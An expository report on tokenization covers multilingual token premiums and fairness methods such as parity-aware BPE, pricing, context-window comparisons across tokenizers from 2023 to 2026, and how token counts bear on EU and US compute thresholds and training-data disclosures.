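Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored higher in most languages when the prompt contained more worked examples. But its context window then held only 4,096 tokens, and in most of the Telugu and Amharic summarisation tests, not even one example fitted. Examples did not help BLOOMZ, the open model in the study. This limit matters less now that context windows are much larger.

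Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects, translated into 16 African languages. For the ten models whose tokens they could count, they compared accuracy with tokens per word in each subject. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons. The relation was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after a correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word.

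These results don't show that the tokenizer caused the errors. A language with little text online gets few vocabulary entries, and the model also learns less about it. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

Two of their models, DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, allow a partial check because they share a base model and a tokenizer. V3 scored 34 points lower on average in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored 23 points lower. The average in the African languages was 54% for V3 and 67% for R1, even though both split text into tokens the same way. Part of the narrowing was unavoidable, because V3 already scored 88% in English and had little room to improve. Still, much of the gap clearly depends on things other than the token count.

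Chiu found a similar pattern across more models. Measures of the tokenizer didn't predict English test scores after controlling for model size, but on a multilingual test, models did better in languages where more words were single tokens. This evidence has the same weakness, since those languages also tend to have more training text. A stronger test would be to train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers.

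### More balanced vocabularies

Petrov and colleagues define fairness as parity, meaning that the same content takes about the same number of tokens in every language. With such a tokenizer, ordinary per-token pricing would also give equal prices across languages, and waiting times and usable context would become more equal. They don't expect perfect parity across many languages, but they think token ratios between languages could come close to 1, or at least fall well below 4.5, the lowest worst-case ratio they report among the tokenizers they tested.

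Developers have already come close to parity within a limited group of languages. MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages, had premiums between 1.01 and 1.26 for 14 of them. However, all of a model's languages must share the entries in its vocabulary. Sarvam-1 reached low premiums for many Indian languages with only 68,000 entries, but it needs over seven times as many tokens for Urdu as for English, and almost 12 times as many for Santali. A larger vocabulary leaves more room for each language but makes the model more expensive to run.

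*The Invisible Language Tax* measured the trade-off by training tokenizers with 50,000 entries on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. With even more French, the premium fell to about 0.75, mostly because English text needed more tokens. A low premium can therefore result from encoding English less efficiently, which doesn't benefit people who write in French.

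#### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed the rule by which a vocabulary grows. Their version works like this:

1. Apply the current vocabulary to a small parallel text and find the language that needs the most tokens for the same content.
2. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in that language's training text.
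3. Merge that pair wherever it occurs, in any language, and repeat.

Suppose the most frequent English pair occurs a million times and the most frequent Amharic pair 5,000 times. Ordinary BPE would merge the English pair because it is more frequent, while the parity-aware version would merge the Amharic pair as long as Amharic needed the most tokens.

Foroutan and colleagues measure fairness by comparing token counts for the same content across languages. They use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all languages have the same count and rises with inequality. In tests with 30 and 60 languages, their method lowered the coefficient by up to 89% compared with ordinary BPE, with almost no loss of overall compression. Models trained with the new tokenizers performed about as well as those trained with ordinary BPE across 12 multilingual benchmarks. This should reassure developers who fear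 a loss of quality, but it also suggests that evening out token counts does not by itself make a model much more accurate.

The method requires a small parallel text and language labels for the training text, and it cannot directly help a language missing from both. It can also keep choosing a language whose token count no longer falls, so one variant limits how often the same language can be chosen. Another variant starts with ordinary merges and switches to the new rule later, which lets the developer decide how much overall compression to give up.

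Neither approach easily fixes existing models, because each model is trained with one particular vocabulary. Adding tokens afterwards is possible but less effective. When *The Invisible Language Tax* added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and the model would still need training on the new tokens.

### Charging for content

A provider could keep its tokenizer and change how it bills, for example by charging per character, as Google's Cloud Natural Language service did in 2023. Petrov and colleagues object that Shan needs over four times as many characters as Yue Chinese for the same content. But prices relative to English would still be much more even than when charging by GPT-4's tokens. Shan would cost 42% more than English instead of 15 times as much, and Yue Chinese would cost 69% less.

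Another option is to calculate the bill with a separate, more balanced tokenizer. Customers could then pay similar amounts for the same content in every language. But the model would still use its original tokenizer, so speakers of languages that need many more tokens would wait longer and have less usable context. The provider would also have to pay to process the extra tokens.

Aun and colleagues show where that leads in a short proposition. Let Φ be the token premium of a language with a given model, λ the provider's cost of processing one token, and p the price for an amount of content that would take one token in English. They assume that a token costs the same to process in every language. The provider's margin on that content is then

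margin = p − λΦ

The margin is negative whenever Φ is greater than p/λ. The table below uses their premiums, with an invented cost of 1.00 and price of 1.50:

| Content | Premium | Price | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Malay, lowest premium | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.22 | +0.28 |
| Malay, highest premium | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.62 | −0.12 |
| Tamil, Gemma 3 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.47 | +0.03 |
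| Tamil, Llama 3 | 7.65 | 1.50 | 7.65 | −6.15 |

A provider that runs Llama 3 would lose money on every Tamil request, and one that runs Gemma 3 would earn almost nothing. Both would earn more by serving English speakers, so equal prices could leave Tamil speakers with fewer models to choose from.

Setting a higher price for Tamil doesn't solve the problem if that price must be the same for all models. Let κ be the highest premium for a language divided by the lowest. Whatever the charge, it will differ from the true cost of at least one model by a fraction of at least

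(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

For Tamil, κ is 7.65 / 1.47, or 5.2, so the error is at least 68%. The charge that comes closest is the harmonic mean of the two costs:

2 × 1.47 × 7.65 / (1.47 + 7.65) = 2.47

At this price, the provider with Gemma 3 receives 68% more than its cost, and the provider with Llama 3 receives 68% less. For Malay, the minimum error is 14%. A charge for content is least accurate for languages whose token counts differ widely between tokenizers, and these are often the languages it is supposed to protect.

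The proposition doesn't rule out equal prices, because a provider could cover the loss by charging everyone slightly more. If 2% of all content were in Tamil and the rest in English, the average cost would rise by 13% with Llama 3's tokenizer but by less than 1% with Gemma 3's. A competitor that served only English could undercut either provider, but it would have only a small cost advantage over the one using Gemma 3's tokenizer. Charging for content is therefore most workable with balanced vocabularies, although they would make it less necessary. It would also reward developers for improving their tokenizers, since they would keep the savings.

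Aun and colleagues favor a different kind of fairness, in which the charge reflects the resources a request uses. They would keep counting each model's own tokens and publish the premium for every language, so a Tamil customer could see which models process Tamil efficiently before signing a contract. This protects customers who can choose their model, but it doesn't guarantee the same price for the same content.

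Ahia and colleagues found that many of the languages with high costs are spoken in poorer regions, where even a bill of the same size would take a larger share of a user's income.

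## Context windows measured in tokens, 2023 to 2026

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, earlier messages, reasoning tokens and the answer all share this window. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes. When a conversation outgrows the window, some services drop the oldest messages. Anthropic instead has Claude summarise them for most paying users, which saves space but loses detail.

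### How window size became a headline figure

GPT-3, released in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of English. ChatGPT's 4,096 tokens in 2023 were still too few for many tasks. According to Google's *Long context*, such limits led developers to adopt retrieval, in which a search program selects relevant passages and passes only those to the model. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) traces the growth from GPT-3's window to 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.2 and a million in DeepSeek-V4.

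Window size became a selling point in 2024. According to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*, Gemini 1.5 Pro supported 128,000 tokens in practice when Google introduced it that February, with a million as an experimental feature. The press soon put window sizes in headlines, as in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. In June 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 50% chance that Google would advertise a window of one million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Pro and a 46% chance that it would advertise two million. One reason for caution was that Google had promised a two-million-token window for Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept it at one million.

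By December 2026, the leading developers' context windows were all about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for all its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, gives the same limits for that model's successor. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports 1,048,576 for Google's model.

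| Model | Context window in native tokens | How input and output share it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Not separately stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | At most 128,000 for output |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | At most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | Input, reasoning and answer draw on the same total |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1,000,000 | Not separately stated |

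The limit can be lower in a particular product. In Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's apps, Haiku 5.5 has a context window of 500,000 tokens instead of a million.

### Converting the limits to a common unit

The advertised windows in the table differ by at most 5%, but each developer counts in its own tokens. Roberts and colleagues convert such limits in two steps, separately for each kind of text:

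1. advertised limit × the model's characters per token = limit in characters
2. limit in characters / reference characters per token = limit in reference tokens

They use the average number of characters per token that Llama 3's tokenizer produces on English essays as the reference. The example below instead uses 4.57, the figure Limisiewicz and colleagues give for Llama 3. The other rates come from Playcode's counts for an English passage and for TypeScript code. The example assumes that GPT-6.2 still uses GPT-4o's tokenizer.

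| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised window | 1,050,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| **English prose** | | |
| Characters per token | 4.66 | 3.33 |
| Limit in characters | 4.9 million | 3.3 million |
| Limit in reference tokens | 1,070,000 | 730,000 |
| **TypeScript code** | | |
| Characters per token | 4.24 | 2.45 |
| Limit in characters | 4.5 million | 2.5 million |
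| Limit in reference tokens | 970,000 | 540,000 |

GPT's window is 5% larger in tokens but holds 47% more of the prose and 82% more of the code. Roberts and colleagues likewise found that models with equal advertised limits could accept different amounts of text. For almost every kind of text, the converted limit was also far below the advertised one.

That shortfall depends on the reference. Llama 3 fits many characters into each token of an English essay, so with that reference, windows look smaller than advertised for almost any other kind of text. If the reference were random identifiers, most windows would look larger than advertised. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models, because dividing both character limits by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The character limits from the first step are therefore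 enough to compare two models on one kind of text.

The differences are much larger in languages with a high token premium. Suppose two models each have a million-token window, one using Gemma 3's tokenizer and the other Llama 3's. Aun and colleagues measured Tamil premiums of 1.47 for Gemma 3 and 7.65 for Llama 3, so the first window fits as much Tamil content as 680,000 tokens of English and the second as much as 131,000. At 1.4 tokens per English word, the first holds the equivalent of about 486,000 English words and the second 93,000, the length of a single novel. Even if the second window were doubled to two million tokens, it would hold less than half as much Tamil as the first.

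Recorded speech takes up even more of the window than most written text. Google Cloud's *Long context* equates the two-million-token window of Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 hours of audio, or about 29 tokens a second. A transcript uses at most about five tokens per second of speech, so the same window could hold transcripts of more than 110 hours of speech.

### The same stated size with less room for text

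Anthropic's change of tokenizer in 2026 reduced the capacity of its windows without changing their advertised size. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave these equivalents for two successive models:

| Model | Window | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 tokens | about 750,000 | about 3.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,000,000 tokens | about 555,000 | about 2.5 million |

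The newer model's window holds 26% fewer words. To hold 750,000 words, it would need about 1.35 million tokens. AI Toolbox, a website with guides to AI products, still lists a capacity of 555,000 words for Claude models released since then.

The ratio between these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. Both rows imply about 4.5 characters per word including spaces, which is low for English prose. Playcode's passage had 3.3 characters per token with the new tokenizer, well above the 2.5 that Anthropic's equivalents imply. Anthropic may have based its estimates on a mix of text that includes code or other languages.

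The loss also varies with the text. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted the same documents with Sonnet 4.6, which has the old tokenizer, and Sonnet 5, which has the new one. Both models have million-token windows. Dividing a million by each count shows how often a document would fit:

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 424 copies | 299 copies | −29% |
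| The same, Spanish | 280 copies | 211 copies | −25% |
| The same, Mandarin Chinese | 300 copies | 298 copies | −1% |
| A Python program | 97,200 lines | 76,300 lines | −22% |

With the old tokenizer, the window fitted 41% more copies in English than in Chinese. The numbers of copies are now almost equal, but only because English takes more tokens than before.

Equivalents in everyday units can also be misleading. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens would be 600,000 to 800,000 words. That range includes Claude's old window but not its new one. Android Authority quotes Google's other equivalents for a million tokens, 1,500 pages or 30,000 lines of code. The code figure works out to about 33 tokens per line, while the Python program above needs 10 per line with Claude's old tokenizer and 13 with the new one. Lines of code vary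 so much in length that a line count gives only a rough idea of what will fit.

### Whose tokens long-context tests count

Long-context tests measure how well models use their context windows, and they usually report text length in tokens. In the best-known kind, the model has to find a fact, the "needle", hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text. Such a test can give every model the same text or the same number of native tokens, but normally not both.

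Tran and Saparov keep the text the same. Their test describes scientific papers and the works they cite, then asks questions such as whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Unrelated program code, essays, books, encyclopedia passages or further citation records fill the remaining space. The text must not exceed the nominal length under any of three tokenizers. At a nominal 200,000 tokens, the text is only about 189,000 tokens for GPT.

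This is a fair way to rank models at a given length, because they all search the same material. However, the stated length doesn't show how full each model's window is, and the text might not fit in the window of a model with a less compact tokenizer. The longest setting is 922,000 tokens, chosen to match GPT-5.6's maximum input. Even if English prose of that length came to 5% fewer GPT tokens, it would be more than 1.2 million tokens for a current Claude model and would not fit in its window.

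*LIFEBench-token* uses native tokens instead. It tests how well a model controls the length of its output, not how well it reads a long input. The original LIFEBench asked for answers of a given number of words or characters. *Length Value Model* (2026) kept the tasks and target numbers but told each model to write that many of its own tokens. A 1,000-token answer in English would be about 4,700 characters from GPT and 3,300 from Claude. The paper uses tokens because they determine how many steps a model takes to write an answer, and it warns that the scores can't be compared with the original ones.

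If a reading test used native tokens in this way, a model with a compact tokenizer would have to search more text at the same nominal length. Tran and Saparov's results suggest roughly how much this could lower its accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000. If accuracy falls by the same amount with every doubling of length, 40% more text would lower it by two to three percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because the decline was not statistically significant and the other model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed between 38% and 44%. A difference of two to three points could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it is much too small to close the gap between Gemini and Luna.

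The distortion could be greater in tests built from artificial text, especially long numbers, because tokenizers differ more on them than on prose. Roberts and colleagues note that in their earlier needle test, lengths differed between tokenizers for the abstract strings of letters and digits common in such experiments.

For ordinary documents, the choice of tokenizer often has little effect on which texts count as long. *LongForge* (2026) lists the average length of nine collections of long-context training examples under the Qwen and Llama tokenizers. Only two neighbouring collections change places when the nine are ranked by length. LongMIT has the highest average, at 69,699 tokens per example with Qwen's tokenizer and 78,131 with Llama's. LongAlpaca's average is slightly lower with Llama's tokenizer than with Qwen's.

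The choice of documents can affect token counts more than the choice of tokenizer. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measures context in bytes. In one of the books it studied, 4,096 bytes held about 1,600 tokens, but in another they held only about 1,000. The tokenizers of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 gave much closer counts on the same text. A test that draws different passages for each length therefore needs to report their size in bytes, even if it uses a single tokenizer.

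### Advertised length and usable length

Many developers and users would say these differences matter less than how well a model uses its window. Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 および Sonnet 4.6 における 1M コンテキストの一般提供を開始*, the Japanese announcement of its million-token window, says the capacity is worthless unless the model can find the right information and reason over all of it. It reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, a long-context test.

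Tran and Saparov's results support the reply. At a nominal length of 200,000 tokens, every model had all the facts it needed, but accuracy fell as the chain of citations grew longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83% and 87% on chains of up to 16 papers and 59% on chains of 32. A larger window would not have helped GPT-5.6 Luna and the three Qwen3.5 models, which answered no questions correctly when they had to count all the papers connected to a given one.

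Some users also complain that chat services use less of the window than their developers advertise. Android Authority reports a user's claim that Gemini's working memory within a conversation drops to about 16,000 tokens, although the model can take in a much larger file at the start. The figure is an estimate from using the service, so it is weak evidence about the model itself.

But even a model that uses its window well can't process a whole document at once if it doesn't fit. At the rates in the example above, a collection of English documents with four million characters comes to about 860,000 tokens for GPT, which is within GPT's input limit. For Claude, it comes to 1.2 million tokens, which is over Claude's limit, so the user has to split the collection, summarise it or search it for relevant passages.

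Usable context lengths also need to be converted before they can be compared, because testers report them in tokens. If GPT and Claude both worked reliably up to 200,000 of their own tokens, GPT could handle about 930,000 characters of English prose and Claude about 670,000.

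## Compute thresholds in law and the token counts behind them, 2023 to 2026

Laws on advanced AI mostly base their thresholds on training compute, not tokens. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. Token counts still matter because the usual formula for training compute multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens. Some disclosure rules also use token counts directly.

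### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's executive order on AI set an early threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report to the US government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into law.

| Threshold | Legal text | Status | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
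| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Indicative, not binding | The model normally counts as general-purpose, so its provider must document it and summarise its training data |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Regulators presume systemic risk, which brings duties to test the model and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | In force | Developers publish transparency reports, and large ones also publish a safety framework |
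| 10²⁶ operations | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |

The first round of amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ unchanged, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows in its text as of 27 July 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can adjust the threshold to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

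The lower European figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final version. The Commission raised the figure to 10²³ because the example models below that level were research projects by non-commercial groups. There can be exceptions on either side of the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

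The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations", including those from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise on redefining the law's scope, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

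New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The original version also had a cost test that required a model's training compute to cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced this test with California's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator can now write further rules. The New York and California laws could both face a federal challenge, since President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

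### How tokens enter the estimate

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × average utilisation

One of the guidelines' examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a calculation that doesn't involve the tokenizer.

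The other method starts from the model's structure. For "some dense" language models, the guidelines give the formula familiar from scaling laws, C = 6ND, and define D as the "total number of training tokens used for training". D therefore counts native tokens, including repeats. In one example, a developer passed 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens. Six of the Commission's eight examples use this formula.

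The tokenizer also affects N, because the guidelines count all parameters, including the rows for vocabulary entries. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained a model with 966 million parameters outside the vocabulary rows. Llama 3's vocabulary adds 279 million and SuperBPE's adds 435 million. SuperBPE needs 26% fewer tokens than Llama 3's tokenizer for the same text, but the formula's result falls by only 17% because of the extra parameters. In their largest model, where the vocabulary is a smaller share of the total, the result falls by 23%.

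### One text on either side of the EU line

Suppose two developers each train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on the same 60 terabytes of English text, in a single pass. One uses Llama 3's tokenizer, at 4.57 bytes per token, and the other uses the same tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, at 3.71.

| | 4.57 bytes per token | 3.71 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 13.1 trillion | 16.2 trillion |
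| Training compute (6ND) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Position relative to 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| Text at which this model reaches 10²⁵ | 63.5 TB | 51.5 TB |

The threshold applies to computation, and the developer with shorter tokens does perform 23% more of it, so both models are counted correctly under the law. The tokenizer changes how much text a developer can process before reaching the threshold.

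Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. The EU uses compute as a rough sign of capability, and for ordinary tokenizers the evidence suggests compute is the better guide. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, models with 3.71 to 6.16 bytes per token, each trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, had losses within 1.4% of one another. Extra steps through the same text can therefore improve a model. Character-level models are an exception, since they did clearly worse at equal compute.

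#### When outsiders estimate compute

Errors arise when someone outside the company estimates D from the amount of text. At the usual 4 bytes per token, 60 terabytes is 15 trillion tokens, which gives 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both models and puts the one with Llama 3's tokenizer on the wrong side of the threshold. The error can be much larger for other languages. For Tamil, the highest token count that Aun and colleagues measured was more than five times the lowest.

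An outsider who has the developer's own token count doesn't need to convert anything. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. If the developers passed all of it through the model once, the formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion = 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model would then be 29% below the EU threshold. A tokenizer that produced 40% more tokens from the same text would bring it almost exactly to the threshold. Playcode measured the same 40% gap between the newest Claude tokenizer and GPT's on an English passage.

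Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain even without a tokenizer error. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

### Larger uncertainties than the tokenizer

The 23% difference in the example is smaller than the error the Commission allows. Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. Around an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that range runs from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it already includes the threshold. Other choices can change the result, or its meaning, by much more:

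| Source of the difference | Size |
|---|---|
| 3.71 instead of 4.57 bytes per token | 1.23 times the compute |
| Error the Commission allows | 30% in either direction |
| Generating 10 trillion synthetic tokens with the 120-billion-parameter model | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP more |
| Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of the active ones | 18 times the compute |
| Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of Matrix | About an eighth of the compute for the same test score |

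The largest error comes from mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters in the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Using only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the threshold and close to the computation performed. Someone estimating the compute of a closed model often doesn't know how many parameters are active, so even an exact token count may be of little help.

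Synthetic data and later training add compute that a count of the main training tokens leaves out. The European Commission expects providers to include the compute for generating non-public synthetic data, even for samples they discard. A developer that keeps 10 of every 100 samples would have to generate 10 trillion tokens to keep one trillion, and all 10 trillion would count. At two FLOP per parameter and token, generating them with the 120-billion-parameter model takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the model with Llama 3's tokenizer would raise its total from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold.

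Some of the Commission's exclusions are harder to justify if compute is meant to indicate capability. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so publishing the generated text could bring the same model back below the threshold. They also need not count the compute used to train a larger model when they train a smaller one on its outputs (distillation), even though the smaller model benefits from that compute.

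Better algorithms and training data let developers build more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models as methods improve, even if the compute estimates are correct and whatever tokenizers the models use. The eightfold saving with FineWeb-Edu's educational web text is one example of such an improvement. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons the threshold was losing its value.

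### Why 6ND fails for models that read bytes

A simple byte model treats each byte as a token, so the formula gives a first estimate if D is the number of bytes. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 60 terabytes would need 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold. But the formula leaves out the compute used by attention, which matters more for byte models because they split a text into more positions.

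The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues gives a way to estimate the missing part. For a standard design, attention adds at most about this fraction to 6ND:

positions in the passage / (12 × model width)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each position. In a model with a width of 8,192, a passage of 8,192 tokens adds about 8%. At 4.57 bytes per token, the same passage is about 37,400 bytes, so it adds about 38% in a byte model of the same width.

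The European Commission's condition for using the 6ND formula appears to contain a mistake. Under it, a dense model is large enough if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context. Even for a context of a million tokens, that is only about 83,000 parameters, so practically every language model would qualify. Kaplan's calculation implies a comparison with the model's width instead. By that test, the formula can fail for ordinary models if they train on very long passages. For a model with a width of 8,192 trained on passages of 131,072 tokens, attention could add more compute than the formula counts.

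No single value of D fits the whole byte latent transformer, because its central part processes segments and the rest processes bytes. Limisiewicz and colleagues use 6ND only for the central part. That part accounts for 24% of the compute per byte in their smallest model, with segments of 4 bytes, and 87% in the largest.

The 6ND formula can overestimate or underestimate training compute. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters and 8-byte segments needs about 2.1 billion FLOP per byte in use, and so about 6.3 billion per byte in training. Applying 6ND to all the parameters gives 40 billion per byte if D is the number of bytes, which is more than six times too much. If D is the number of segments, it gives 5 billion, which is 20% too little. A developer has to add up the operations of each part of the model or use the hardware method.

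### Criteria and disclosures stated in tokens

The tokenizer has a more direct effect where a legal text uses tokens to measure data. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, including "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The same 40 terabytes of English would be 8.8 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token and 10.8 trillion with one that averages 3.71.

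This difference is unlikely to decide a case by itself. Annex XIII sets no minimum number of tokens, and the Commission also weighs parameters, compute, test results and numbers of users. The annex mentions tokens only as an example of a measure, so the Commission could ask for bytes without changing the law. Annex XII, which lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models, similarly gives "context window length" as an example of maximum input size.

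#### The public summary of training data

Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three size bands for text:

- "Less than 1 billion tokens"
- From 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens
- "More than 10 trillions tokens"

The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, so the choice of tokenizer changes a dataset's band only near the ends of that range. The 40 terabytes in the example above would fall in the middle band at 4.57 bytes per token and in the top band at 3.71. The effect is larger for small datasets in some languages, which matters because a company that modifies an existing model reports only the data it used for the change. Based on the premiums that Aun and colleagues measured, Tamil text with the content of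 200 million English tokens would be about 290 million tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer, which is in the bottom band, and 1.5 billion with Llama 3's, which is in the middle band.

The Commission chose broad bands partly to protect trade secrets. Providers may give a size in another unit instead, but they need not identify the tokenizer. The form mentions "the compression or tokenization methodologies applied for the data size calculation" only among the optional comments. An earlier, stricter proposal from Open Future (2024), a European policy group, would have required providers to report total tokens, details of the tokenization "for better comparability", and the size in gigabytes. In January 2025, the AI Office (2025), the Commission's AI regulator, presented a draft that let providers choose between tokens and bytes.

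On its form, the Swiss AI Initiative ticked the top band and entered "17 trillion tokens" in the space for a different unit. The token count is far more informative than the band, but it still gives no size in bytes, which shows how easily the alternative can lose its purpose.

The same template requires providers to list the largest websites from which they collected text, which for most means the top 10% of internet domains by "the size of the content scraped". WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says it is unclear whether size means file size, tokens or something else. The choice could change which sites appear, because a Burmese site needs about five times as many bytes as an English site with the same content, but 11.7 times as many tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer.

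Missing summaries are a more basic obstacle to comparing datasets. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reports that it found 80 published summaries but could not find one for another 46 models that it thinks need one. The AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

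#### The confidential documentation

The AI Office can request more exact figures. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that follow it fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, where they give the size of their training data to at least two significant figures, along with "the definition of the unit of data points". The form's examples of units include tokens, documents and images. A provider could meet the definition requirement by writing "tokens", but the name of the tokenizer and the average bytes per token would make the number far more useful.

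The form also covers the compute needed to run a model and suggests "generating 100000 tokens" as a test task. Two dense models with 120 billion parameters would each need about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, leaving out attention. If one averaged 4.57 bytes of English per token and the other 3.71, they would produce 457,000 and 371,000 bytes. The models would appear equally efficient, although the first would produce 23% more text for the same compute.

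### Choosing a tokenizer to stay below the line

A developer could use the tokenizer to keep a model below a compute threshold, but only by planning for it before training. Providers have to estimate their compute before the main training run, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. In the example, the developer with 3.71 bytes per token could get below 10²⁵ FLOP in several ways:

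- switch to 4.57 bytes per token and keep both the model and the text
- remove 8.5 terabytes of text
- reduce the model from 120 billion to 103 billion parameters

Switching to a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens from the same text reduces training compute, which is what the threshold measures, just as removing text or shrinking the model would. Of the three, it seems to give up the least because the model is still trained on all the text, but the developer loses the computation that the extra tokens would have used.

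Lengthening tokens further would probably do more harm than good. With SuperBPE, at 6.16 bytes per token, the 120-billion-parameter model could process the 60 terabytes with only 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, at the largest compute budget that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, SuperBPE's loss was 0.010 bits per byte higher than ordinary BPE's. Interpolating between their results suggests that ordinary BPE could reach SuperBPE's loss with about a third less compute. SuperBPE's disadvantage also grew with the budget. These experiments used at most one five-thousandth of the EU threshold, so the size of the disadvantage for a frontier model is uncertain.

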